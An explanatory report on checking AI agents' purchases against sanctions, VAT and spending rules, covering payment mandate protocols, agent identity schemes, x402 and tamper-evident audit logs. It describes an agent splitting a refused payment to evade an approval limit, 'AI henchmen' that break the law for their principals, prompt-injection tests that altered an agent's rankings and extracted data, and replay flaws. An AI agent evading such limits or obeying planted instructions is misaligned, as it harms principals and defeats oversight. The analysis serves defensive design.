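# Checking AI agents' economic transactions against rules in real time

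## What it means to check an agent's transactions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with little step-by-step human instruction. Where a chatbot can recommend a train, an agent can open the railway's website, fill in the passenger's details and buy the ticket. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal. Agents now spend real money, so principals, banks and tax authorities need to know whether anyone can test each purchase against the rules that apply to it, before the money moves or soon after.

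The rules include sanctions laws that forbid trade with certain companies, tax laws that specify what an invoice must contain, and the spending limits that most firms set for whoever buys on their behalf. A transaction is the whole exchange these rules apply to, usually an order, an invoice, a delivery and one or more payments. The payments travel over a payment rail, which is a system that carries money between accounts, such as a card network or an instant bank transfer service. They become final at settlement.

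A gate enforces a rule by checking a transaction before it goes through, when the check can still stop it. An after-the-fact audit enforces a rule by checking stored records once the transaction has happened. An audit comes too late to stop a payment, but it can lead to a refund, a fine or the end of the agent's access to the company account. It can also use facts that nobody had when the payment was made.

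### How much agents buy today

A few consumer agents could already place and pay for orders in 2025, but such agents reached a wide public only in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. It can book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). OpenAI introduced a rival, Dots, later in September, at first for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened Dots to the $20 tier and, for the first time, to users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight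 with Meta Muse*, 2026).

Setting up an account doesn't mean letting an agent do the shopping, and the spending figures are much smaller. Stripe, a payment processor whose Link wallet connects AI assistants to bank accounts, recorded $20 million of agent-placed orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) compares that with the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same period in 2025. By that comparison, agents account for about one dollar in 2,000. Low trust may be part of the reason. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

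Agent orders are growing fast from that base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the merchants that use the company's fraud-prevention service, put them at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. Forter has a commercial interest in the subject, and a multiple that large mostly reflects how few such orders there were a year earlier. More relevant to checking, only 20% of agent orders in the week of 23 November went through a commerce protocol, a standard format for agents and shops to exchange the details of a sale. For the other 80%, the shop may have had little more information than what an agent entered in an ordinary web form.

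The sums can also be large. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some agent purchases topped $10,000, based on Stripe's data.

### An order from Lyon to Milan

Suppose a firm in Lyon gives a purchasing agent the job of keeping its workshop in stock. The agent finds a supplier in Milan, orders €12,000 of parts and pays in three instalments of €4,000. Four rules apply:

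- R1: a payment above €5,000 needs human approval.
- R2: the supplier must not be under sanctions.
- R3: the invoice must carry the right VAT treatment.
- R4: one order may not be split to avoid R1.

R1 and R4 are the firm's own policy, while R2 and R3 are law. Sanctions are government bans on dealing with particular people, companies or countries. VAT, or value added tax, is the European sales tax. When a business sells goods to a business in another EU country, the seller normally charges no VAT and the buyer accounts for it in its own country.

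R1 applies to a single payment, R2 to a company, R3 to a document, and R4 to an order and the reason it was structured that way. A gate that reads only payment amounts would apply R1 three times, get €4,000 each time and let all three through, so the firm would have spent €12,000 without any human reviewing the payments.

Whether that broke R4 depends on why there were three instalments, which the bank statement doesn't show. The Milan supplier may always bill a third on order, a third on dispatch and a third on delivery, in which case the agent did nothing wrong. Or the agent may have first tried to pay €12,000 at once, been refused, and then made three smaller payments.

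The result also depends on when the check runs and what data it has. A gate with access to the order could compare the €12,000 total with the instalment plan before the first payment left. If it had access only to the bank account, it could not detect a pattern from a single €4,000 payment. An audit a month later would have all three payments, the order and the invoices, but it would have the refused €12,000 payment only if someone had recorded the refusal.

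### Authority, lawfulness and proof

An order like this one can raise three different concerns: whether the agent had the authority to place it, whether it was lawful, and whether anyone could prove either point later. An order can be satisfactory in one respect and not in another. If the firm told its agent to buy from Milan and the supplier is under sanctions, the agent had authority for an unlawful purchase. The agent may also buy legal parts that the firm never authorised it to buy. And a purchase that was both lawful and authorised may leave no record except a line on a bank statement, which is weak evidence in a tax inspection.

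An agent's authority to make a payment can be hard to establish. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that most payment regimes require a payment order to be traceable to an authorised instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. With an AI agent, there may be no instruction for the particular payment. Someone in Lyon said, in effect, "keep us in stock", but nobody at the firm specified €4,000 or the supplier's name. Davidovic and Tourpe call this the instruction gap. They discuss a remedy called a mandate, which is a machine-readable statement, usually signed, of what the principal has authorised the agent to do.

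If the agent invents a bank account number and sends an instalment to a stranger, it is hard to tell under existing regulations whether that is unauthorised use of the account or negligence by the user, according to the IMF note. Where a bank must refund unauthorised use but may refuse to refund negligence, this classification determines who loses the €4,000. In a dispute between principal and agent, liability depends on whether the agent stayed within its authority and on whether the harm came from the agent's own conduct or from the principal's instructions. Both can be hard to establish when the agent is an autonomous system.

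Banks use the term "know your agent" for establishing an agent's authority, after the "know your customer" checks they run on account holders. Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant, told a conference in September 2026 that a financial institution needs to know who the agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorised it. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Ant's international arm, Mastercard and Visa have begun work on a shared framework through an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank. The framework is meant to let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise trusted agents across one another's systems.

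Good answers to everything on Bian's list would still leave R2 and R3 open, because an agent with proven identity and authority can pay a sanctioned supplier or accept a faulty invoice. Benson Wong, head of digital at JPMorgan Private Bank, told Gordon's readers that in the bad outcomes Wong had seen, the trouble always lay in the operating model, processes, compliance and controls, never in the agent's technology. That is one banker's experience, but it fits the Lyon order, where €12,000 goes out unreviewed even though the agent buys the right parts and the gate applies R1 correctly.

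### Intent, authorisation and settlement

Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers, which makes it easier to decide where each check belongs. In the intent layer, the agent turns a loose goal into a structured proposal. It searches for suppliers, compares prices, may negotiate, and produces an order and a payment plan. In the authorisation layer, fixed rules determine whether the proposal may go ahead. These rules include the limits in the mandate, sanctions screening, money-laundering filters, and caps on how much or how often an agent may spend. In the settlement layer, a payment rail executes the approved instruction unchanged and makes it final. A proposal that fails at authorisation either stops there or goes back to the agent for revision.

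The IMF note confines the AI's open-ended reasoning to the intent layer. The large language models behind today's agents sample their text from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. The other two layers should be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. One reason is that if the Lyon firm disputes a payment, the bank must be able to rerun the check on the same data and get the same answer. Developers can make a model's output vary less by lowering its "temperature" setting, and in finance they usually do. Davidovic and Tourpe reply that this doesn't guarantee identical results, and that a model's decision on an individual payment still lacks the legal interpretability that authorisation requires.

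The other reasons are finality and accountability. If an agent guesses wrong in the intent layer, a rule can still reject its proposal, but a wrong guess at settlement moves money that the payer may never get back. Fixed rules provide accountability because particular people chose them. Someone at the Lyon firm set the €5,000 limit, and governments decided who belongs on the sanctions list. In the note, "deterministic" describes how the rules run once people have made them, and people remain in charge of what the rules are. The note accepts that some limited settlement tasks, such as reconciling accounts, would be feasible for agents, but it excludes agents from settlement by design, for the sake of legal certainty.

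This is more a recommendation for how to build payment systems than a description of existing ones, and the note's own examples don't quite fit it. Card networks already use machine learning to score transactions for fraud risk, and the note describes a Visa product that automatically approves, declines or flags bank transfers based on such scores. This is compatible with the three layers if the model's score only informs the decision and a fixed rule determines it. For example, a rule that declines any payment with a risk score above 90 is reproducible if the score is stored, although it may remain unclear why the model gave a payment a 93.

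The authorisation layer can easily check R1 and R2, since one compares a number with a limit and the other looks up a name. It can also check R3 if the gate receives the invoice as data. R4 is harder to check there because it depends on why the agent chose three instalments. The agent made that choice in the intent layer, and the authorisation layer receives only the finished plan. The revision loop adds to the difficulty. If a gate rejects a €12,000 payment and returns it to the agent, three payments of €4,000 are an obvious revision, and an agent could choose them just to complete the order, without intending to evade a rule.

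### Outside checks and law-following agents

Gates and audits check the agent from outside. Another approach is to build the restraint into the agent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design them to comply. Such an agent would be loyal to its principal only within the law and would refuse illegal instructions. Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code. The paper argues that AI progress has made this picture outdated, because current models can read and reason about laws as written.

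Their proposal has limits that matter for commerce. It does not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and gives priority to central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs). They think the case for such requirements is strongest where agents exercise government power, and are unsure when the requirements are justified elsewhere. A private firm's order for machine parts is well outside these core areas.

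O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with what they call AI henchmen. A henchman is loyal to its principal and breaks the law when doing so serves the principal and it expects to get away with it. It can still be cautious, like a drug smuggler, in their comparison, who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would put the whole cargo at risk. They warn that a market for such agents may exist by default, since making an agent loyal does not make it law-abiding.

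Outside checks do work on a henchman, but only as far as they reach. If the bank reliably screens every payee, an agent of this kind in Lyon gains nothing by choosing a sanctioned supplier. If nobody compares invoices with tax returns, it has a motive to accept a wrong VAT treatment whenever that saves the firm money. A law-following agent would get the VAT right in both worlds, which is the best argument for wanting one even where checks exist. (R1 and R4 are a different matter. They are company policy, so what they need from the agent is loyalty to the firm, and a respect for law adds little.)

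A gate that the agent cannot alter is useful even when the agent is inclined to obey the law. Such an agent can still misread an invoice or rely on last month's sanctions list. An attacker can also hijack it through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a supplier's web page. The gate still works in those cases. It also matters that the supplier in Milan, the bank and the French tax authority can inspect a signed approval or an invoice, but not an agent's motives. O'Keefe and colleagues present designing agents to obey the law as a complement to holding principals liable afterwards, which requires evidence of what the agent did.

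Restraint inside the agent has its clearest advantage when applying a rule requires judgment. No field in a payment record shows whether the agent misled the Milan supplier about a competing offer, so a gate that checks the record can't detect the lie. An agent that understands the prohibition could decline to lie.

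## Linking a payment to an agent and its principal

The €5,000 limit in R1 applies to one firm in Lyon. Another firm may let its agent spend €50,000, so a gate can't check a €12,000 request against the right limit unless it can identify the firm whose agent sent it. R3 also requires the buyer's identity, because the VAT treatment depends on who the buyer is and where it is registered. R4 requires even more information, because detecting a payment split into three means linking all three parts to one agent and one order. Only R2, the sanctions check on the supplier, requires no information about the agent.

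To apply most rules, a checker has to know which agent acted, for whom, and within what limits. A payment from a company account identifies the account holder and little else. If the agent logged in with an employee's password, the employee appears to the bank to have made the payment.

Newer schemes give the agent its own pair of cryptographic keys. The holder signs a document with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the document since.

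### A signed mandate, step by step

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the principal's authorisation into two documents. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. One of these companies is the credential provider, which supplies the card or account details. In Lyon, this could be the firm's bank.

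Suppose the Lyon agent has found the Milan supplier and wants authority to pay in three instalments. The process runs as follows:

1. The agent drafts the terms of the two mandates.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the terms to the firm's purchasing manager. This is a screen, perhaps in the bank's app, that runs fixed code and contains no language model. When the manager approves, the surface produces signed mandates. They are "open" at this stage because they set limits without naming a final purchase. They include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
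3. The supplier sends the agent a signed checkout document with the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this purchase with its own key. Both contain a hash of the supplier's document, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. The hash ties the payment to the order.
5. The supplier verifies the checkout mandate and the bank verifies the payment mandate. Each follows the signatures back to the manager's approval and tests the purchase against every limit. A limit that the verifier's software doesn't recognise counts as failed.
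6. Each verifier returns a signed receipt, whether it accepted or refused.

Verifiers can rely on the manager's approval only as far as they trust whoever vouches for it. AP2's *Agent Authorization* offers two arrangements. In the first, an outside issuer, such as a bank, can give the manager a digital credential that works for any number of agents, and verifiers need to trust only the issuer. In the second, the company that provides the agent can sign the mandate itself after the manager has approved it. This is simpler, but every supplier and bank must decide which providers to trust, and the provider must keep the signing key where the agent can't access it. Under either arrangement, the mandate records a user's approval, but company law and the firm's own rules determine whether that user had the power to commit the firm.

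The limits themselves come from a short list in AP2's *Payment Mandate*. Filled in for Lyon, the payment mandate could look like this:

| Field or limit | Value for the Lyon agent | What the verifier tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's public key | Key of the purchasing agent | This agent signed the closed mandate |
| Allowed payees | The Milan supplier | The payee is on the list |
| Amount range | Up to €5,000 | Each single payment is in range |
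| Recurrence | On demand, at most 3 times | The agent has uses left |
| Budget | €12,000 | Earlier payments plus this one stay within the total |
| Reference | Hash of the open checkout mandate | The order falls under that mandate |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | The mandate is still valid |

The amount range expresses R1. An agent trying to pay €12,000 at once has to go back to the trusted surface, where the manager sees the final order and signs for it directly. The budget partly implements R4, since a manager who signs a mandate with a €12,000 budget has seen and approved that total. If the manager had set the budget at €5,000, the second instalment would have failed because it would have brought the total to €8,000.

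This works less well for the firm's actual instruction, which was to keep the workshop in stock. A mandate for that might allow thirty payments a quarter to several suppliers, up to a total of €60,000. Three payments of €4,000 to Milan would then pass every test in the table, and R4 would be no better protected than before. AP2 allows new types of limit, so the firm could add one on the total per order, but any bank whose software didn't support it would have to refuse the payment.

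Enforcing a budget also requires a running total of payments. AP2 specifies how to calculate it, but a bank can only count the payments it sees, and its total may be incomplete because a mandate can allow more than one card or account. AP2 is also inconsistent about units. Its definition of the amount range calls for whole cents, but the example beside it gives a maximum of 100.50 dollars. If one verifier reads the field in cents and another reads it in dollars, the limits they enforce will differ by a factor of 100.

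AP2's receipts may be its most useful part for the splitting problem. If a bank refuses a €12,000 payment and three payments of €4,000 arrive just afterwards, the signed refusal that AP2 requires the bank to issue provides evidence that an ordinary bank statement lacks. However, the bank must send the refusal to the agent, and the specification doesn't cover how long anyone keeps it.

A mandate is harder to withdraw than to issue. AP2 relies mainly on expiry. It recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample payment mandate in the specification lasts one hour. But a mandate for instalments that end on delivery may need to last three months. If the firm drops the agent in the second week, the signatures on the mandate remain valid in Milan. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls for shopping agents to offer a way to manage active mandates,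 but leaves out of scope how a separate trusted surface, such as the bank's app, would do the same. In practice, the firm can call the bank, because the agent needs a payment credential from the bank for each instalment.

### Card-network credentials and x402

Visa vets agents and gives each one it approves a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent signs its requests to a shop's website with this key. The shop's server rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key, as described in Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. A valid signature shows that the request came from an approved agent and that nobody changed it on the way.

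Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* is also meant to show a shop that the agent acts for a specific, authenticated user and carries valid instructions for the purchase. It has further signatures for recognising the customer and for payment. But vetting happens before the purchase, and no signature can show that an approved agent understood what its user wanted.

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and released the specification as open source. The scheme focuses on evidence of what the user approved. The draft, agent-intent's *Verifiable Intent*, builds a credential in layers. The card issuer signs the first, which ties a person to a card and lasts about a year, according to the documentation site Legal Context Protocol. The user signs the second, which contains the limits. If the agent acts alone, it adds a third layer containing the purchase it chose. If the user confirms the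 final values, the agent only forwards the first two layers.

Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two contributions as complementary. He says AP2 standardises how the parties define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardises how they prove it. The Mastercard draft mentions the EU's payment rules for information only and does not claim to comply with them, so a French bank that holds a flawless credential must still check that the payment met the EU's authentication requirements.

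x402 is a much thinner scheme. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, developed it so that software could pay for web services directly, and named it after the web's status code for "Payment Required". A server answers a request with a price. The buyer's software signs an authorisation to transfer that amount, typically in a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to a currency), and an intermediary known as a facilitator verifies the authorisation and settles it on a blockchain.

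In version 1 of x402, the signed authorisation has six fields: the paying address, the receiving address, the amount, a start time, an end time and a one-time number that prevents reuse. The specification's example is valid for 65 seconds. None of the fields identifies an agent, a principal or the goods. In version 2, a payment can instead carry a delegation that identifies a delegator, according to documentation from Fireblocks, a digital-asset company. A checker can then see that one account acted for another, but still needs outside information to connect either account to a particular firm. AP2 could supply that information, and Google's code samples include an agent that pays through x402 under an AP2 mandate.

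| Scheme | Who signs | What valid signatures prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | User or agent provider, then the agent | The purchase fits limits that the user approved | Which company's agent it is |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The approved agent | An agent that Visa vetted sent this request | Whether the agent understood its user |
| agent-intent (Mastercard's Verifiable Intent) | Card issuer, user, agent | What this cardholder approved | Whether the payment met legal requirements |
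| x402 | The paying account | The key holder approved this transfer | Agent, principal, goods and spending limits |

A supplier that wants to serve every agent would have to support several of these schemes. Visa limited its first specifications, published in October 2025, to its own network, but promised to work with standards bodies and Coinbase. Gordon describes a "know your agent" framework that Ant, Mastercard and Visa are developing through Singapore's BuildFin.ai platform to address the same problem. If networks accepted each other's approvals, an agent would not have to be vetted by each one. But one network's mistake in approving an agent would then spread to the others, so it is important that the companies agree on a vetting standard as well as a message format.

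### Algorithm tags and agent IDs

Financial markets have had a simple form of agent identification since January 2018, when the EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) took effect. Trading firms must flag orders generated by an algorithm and include a label identifying the algorithm. In reports on completed trades, they state separately which person or algorithm made the investment decision and which was responsible for execution. Each label must refer to one set of code or one trading strategy, and firms may not reuse it for another. A supervisor who finds a suspicious pattern of orders can trace the label to the firm and ask about the algorithm.

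Each of these labels is the firm's statement about itself and comes with no proof. People can rely on it because the firm could lose its licence and the exchange knows its members. The Milan supplier has no such relationship with a stranger's purchasing agent, so the payment schemes use cryptography. The labels also suit language-model agents poorly, because two copies of one purchasing agent can run identical code and behave differently if their principals gave them different instructions.

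In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose attaching an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that anyone who deals with that instance can look up information about it. The ID would distinguish the Lyon workshop's agent from another customer's copy of the same product, but it would not show that the firm had authorised anything.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues link an agent to the user it acts for. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with" buttons on websites, and use three tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and the third records which powers the user has delegated to the agent. They would also let users describe permissions in ordinary language, which software would turn into access rules that people can audit.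 This is convenient, but an instruction such as "keep us in stock" doesn't set a spending limit or name suppliers, so the tokens could prove a delegation that the user didn't quite intend.

### Stolen keys, false agents and lost principals

A signature proves that someone used a key, but not that the owner did. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, developers cannot reliably prevent prompt injection, so the protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker. It limits what a thief can do with a stolen mandate. Someone who copies a closed payment mandate can't spend it on a different order, because the mandate contains a hash of the original order. A thief can't use an open mandate without the agent's key, but one who has both can spend up to the mandate's limits until it expires.

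An agent provider's signing key is the more valuable target, because in the provider-based arrangement an attacker could use it to produce mandates in any customer's name. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* lists forged mandates among the protocol's weaknesses and recommends protecting keys with dedicated hardware.

A bot can also claim to be a well-known agent, but a shop that checks Visa's signatures will reject the claim because the bot lacks that agent's private key. AP2 leaves identifying agents to the commerce protocol around it. As Forter's figures showed, most agent orders still bypass such protocols, so a shop may have no signature to check.

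Outdated mandates are harder to catch than forged ones because every signature on them is genuine. If the Lyon firm lowers its limit from €5,000 to €2,000 while the old mandate runs until March, the bank's software will keep approving €4,000 payments unless it receives notice of the change. A draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, would solve this with a status list that verifiers can check to see whether the issuer has withdrawn a token.

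When agents hire other agents, the principal can become impossible to identify from the payment. Suppose the Lyon agent asks a freight agent to arrange delivery, and the freight agent uses a third agent to book a courier. The third agent pays the courier, who may not know that the customer is a firm in Lyon. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents. In the IETF draft, each agent in the chain adds a sealed entry and can only narrow the authority it received, so an agent with €4,000 to spend could pass on €300 but not €5,000.

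Knowing who delegated to whom doesn't show whether the instructions changed as they were passed on. Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance*, propose a second chain that records what each agent produced and how the content changed along the way. With that record, the Lyon firm could find where "fragile, by Friday" became "by Friday". Both documents are Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless renewed, and neither is an adopted standard.

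### What security tests have found

One group of researchers derived security rules from x402's public specification and tested 15 major facilitators against them on live systems. It found 49 violations and 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Four Pillars' *Centralized Responsibility Is All x402 Needs*. Attackers could use the flaws to get goods without paying, steal assets, block a service, or abuse the fees that a blockchain charges for each transaction. The researchers informed the operators privately, and some have fixed the problems.

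Other tests found that some x402 services accepted several simultaneous copies of the same payment proof and delivered the paid response more than once, while the blockchain recorded a single payment. The signature was genuine. The services were vulnerable because there was a gap between verifying a payment and settling it, and nothing limited each payment to one delivery. An auditor who looked only at the ledger would find one correct payment and no sign of the extra deliveries.

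Testers of AP2 built a working shopping agent and used planted instructions to change its product rankings and extract user data. A signature check can't detect this manipulation because the agent is still correctly identified. AP2's defence against reuse of a mandate also has a weakness. The protocol makes the part of the shopping agent that runs on a language model responsible for not approving several orders at once under the same open mandate. It recommends but doesn't require that fixed code check each closed mandate before the agent signs it. Banks and networks may reject the duplicates, but the specification doesn't require them to.

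### Who pays when an agent exceeds its mandate

In the autumn of 2026, lawmakers, regulators and banks were still debating how to link a payment to an agent and its principal. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that at a US House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September, members pressed the stablecoin issuer Circle on the identity controls needed when software initiates a transaction. On 16 November, financial officials in different parts of the world raised two related problems: how to hold institutions accountable for the agents they deploy, and how an institution can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) takes this as a sign that regulators are converging on which problems to solve, but they are still some way from agreeing on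 who pays.

The most direct discussion took place at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned company that runs US payment systems. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) describes how a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. An agent with a single shopping task could also get access to more of the account than the purchase requires.

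A customer's right to dispute a payment also depends on the type of card. Under US rules for debit cards and bank transfers, a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account and had not yet told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to make payments. Those rules were written for people, and how they apply to software is debatable. Credit-card holders can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed.

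A New York enforcement attorney on the panel argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This is reasonable because the provider can make the agent more reliable and the customer can't. The argument is weaker if the customer approved careless limits, and it depends on being able to establish what the instructions were.

Mandates help with that last point. AP2 doesn't assign liability, but it lets the parties combine the two mandates and their receipts as evidence in a dispute. If the Lyon agent sends €4,000 to a company not on the payee list and the bank allows it, the documents show that the bank failed to apply a limit it had received. If the agent buys the wrong parts from the right supplier for €4,000, the payment was within the payment mandate, and the firm would have to turn to the agent's provider or show that its checkout mandate specified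 the parts. A loosely drafted mandate therefore leaves more of the risk with the firm that signed it.

As a business, the Lyon firm also has less statutory protection than a consumer. EU payment law lets banks and business customers agree on their own terms for who must prove that a payment was authorised and how much of the loss the payer bears, so the firm's account contract may already set these terms.

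## Keeping a record that can be trusted

Proving that a firm authorised a payment requires records. For the parts order, the Lyon firm's bank statement has three lines, each with a date, a payee and the sum of €4,000. An auditor checking whether the agent followed the rules needs a much more detailed record and some reason to believe that nobody has edited it.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work out what the record must contain by starting from the conclusion an auditor hopes to reach. They write it as a verdict with five slots, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and each slot requires the record to meet one condition. Suppose that a gate refused a payment of €12,000 and the Lyon agent then paid in three parts. For the second instalment, the verdict might look like this:

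| Slot | Condition | Auditor's question | Second instalment |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | What happened? | €4,000 went to the Milan supplier's account |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The gate had refused €12,000 an hour before the first instalment |
| ν | Policy checkability | Did it comply? | R1: yes, €4,000 is under the limit |
| r | Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The purchasing agent, under the manager's mandate |
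| σ | Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | The recorder signed each entry |

Each condition can fail while the other four hold. For example, a log can contain every payment, but if each entry records only that the agent called the payment tool, no one can reconstruct any of the payments from it. Nian and colleagues therefore measure action recoverability by both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields that the log preserves for each one.

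Existing tools are especially weak at recording context, and rarely represent retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as separate phases. If the log omits the refusal, the three Lyon payments look like ordinary instalments. An auditor also can't assume that no refusal occurred because the log doesn't show one, since the software may have failed to record it. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might solve this, but the paper leaves it as an open problem.

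Responsibility for a transaction extends to every party in the chain behind it, so a log that names only the agent that booked the courier omits the Lyon firm that wanted the delivery.

The paper defines an agent's run as auditable when every measure reaches a threshold chosen for that deployment. It gives no guidance on setting these thresholds, so two firms with very different logs could both call their agents auditable.

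### One missing field

Nian and colleagues limit policy checkability to structural rules, which a machine can check using recorded fields. They leave open the problem of checking rules that need judgment, which a model might assess from the stored record. Even for a structural rule, a check has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell.

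Their main formal result concerns the third outcome. Every structural rule needs certain fields, and if one is missing from every log entry that could bear on the rule, the rule is undecidable from that log. The proof takes a few lines, since a decision requires all the needed fields and the entries taken together lack one.

Suppose the Lyon agent makes a single payment of €12,000, and the log records the time, payee, amount and invoice number but has no field for approval. Because the payment is above €5,000, R1 depends on whether a person approved it. The log would look the same either way, so no analysis of it can determine whether the payment complied with R1, and logging more large payments in the same format would not help.

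The three payments of €4,000 can still be decided from the amount alone, because R1 doesn't require approval for them. The proposition treats the needed fields as a fixed list, so taken literally, it would make these payments undecidable too. Working out the needed fields for each payment is more accurate. The warning still holds, because the missing field is needed for exactly the payments that R1 is meant to control.

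A firm can use the same reasoning to design its log. It starts with the rules and lists what each one needs:

| Rule | Fields the log needs | What a bank statement has |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Amount, who approved it and when | Amount |
| R2 | Supplier's legal identity, version of the sanctions list, result of the check | Payee's name |
| R3 | Invoice, both firms' VAT numbers, where the goods went | Nothing useful |
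| R4 | Order number and total, instalment plan, refused attempts | Separate payments |

The bank statement for a €12,000 payment isn't enough to check rules R1, R3 and R4, and it isn't enough for R2 either if several companies share the payee's name. The firm has to list these gaps before the agent starts work, because an auditor can't recover information that nobody recorded and that left no other trace. Scanning the agent's code first can help find gaps, for example by showing that the payment function has nowhere to store an approval.

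### A hash chain over three payments

A complete log is still weak evidence if the firm can quietly edit it. In a tamper-evident log, later changes can be detected, and the usual way to build one is a hash chain. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and the recorder computes the new entry's hash over its contents and that earlier hash together. For the Lyon payments, with invented four-character hashes in place of the usual 64 characters, the chain could look like this:

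| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March, €4,000 to the Milan supplier | 0000 | 8f21 |
| 2 | 16 March, €4,000 to the Milan supplier | 8f21 | c47a |
| 3 | 30 March, €4,000 to the Milan supplier | c47a | 19de |

In April, an employee changes the amount in entry 2 to €5,000 to cover up a missing €1,000. The altered entry's hash is 70b3. If the employee leaves the old hash, c47a, in place, it no longer matches entry 2. If the employee replaces it with 70b3, entry 2 matches its hash, but entry 3 still contains c47a. Replacing c47a in entry 3 changes that entry's hash too, from 19de to e502.

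A computer can make all these corrections to a chain of three entries in less than a millisecond, producing a false log that is consistent throughout. The chain therefore protects the payments only if someone holds at least one hash that the forger can't change. An accountant who wrote down 19de on 30 March will find e502 in its place and know that somebody has altered the log.

The forgery is harder if the recorder signs every entry with a private key. An employee without the key can recompute the hashes but can't produce valid signatures for the altered entries, though whoever controls the key still can. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) includes among its examples of broken systems a recorder that replaces an old entry and generates a new seal for it. The paper's guarantees assume that nobody has taken over the recorder's signing key. This is a large assumption if the Lyon firm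 runs the recorder and a tax inspector suspects the firm itself.

An outside witness removes much of that problem. Every evening, the firm could send its latest hash to its bank or accountant, who stores it with the date and doesn't need to see the payments. If the firm later rewrites an earlier day, its log will no longer match the stored hash. The stored hash also helps to show whether the firm has deleted entry 3, which leaves a valid chain of two entries, or has shown one version of the log to the bank and another to the tax authority. It can't reveal changes that the firm makes before sending the day's hash. The signed receipts in AP2 serve a similar purpose for single payments, because the bank issues them and can keep its own copy.

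Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a log on four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them.
- Level 2: hashes link the entries, so changing one breaks the links after it.
- Level 3: the recorder signs entries or batches of entries, so outsiders can verify them without relying on the original system.

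The scale has no level for outside witnesses. A firm that signs its own log and holds the signing key reaches Level 3, as does a firm that also sends its hashes to a bank. Signing an old log doesn't raise it to Level 3 for the period before the signature, because the signature shows only that nobody has changed the log since.

### Evidence that agents can keep such records

The paper supports its case with three sets of tests, all using the research group's own tools. In one, the group ran a program called Agent Audit on the code of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The program reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without validating it. If a payment tool worked that way, a manipulated model could give it any account number.

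These findings are only indirect evidence about logs. Nian and colleagues use them because they reason that a project without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, a later version of the tool produced 680 findings and then classified 615 of them as likely false positives. That rate may not apply to the six projects, but it is a reason to treat the 617 findings as warnings rather than proven flaws.

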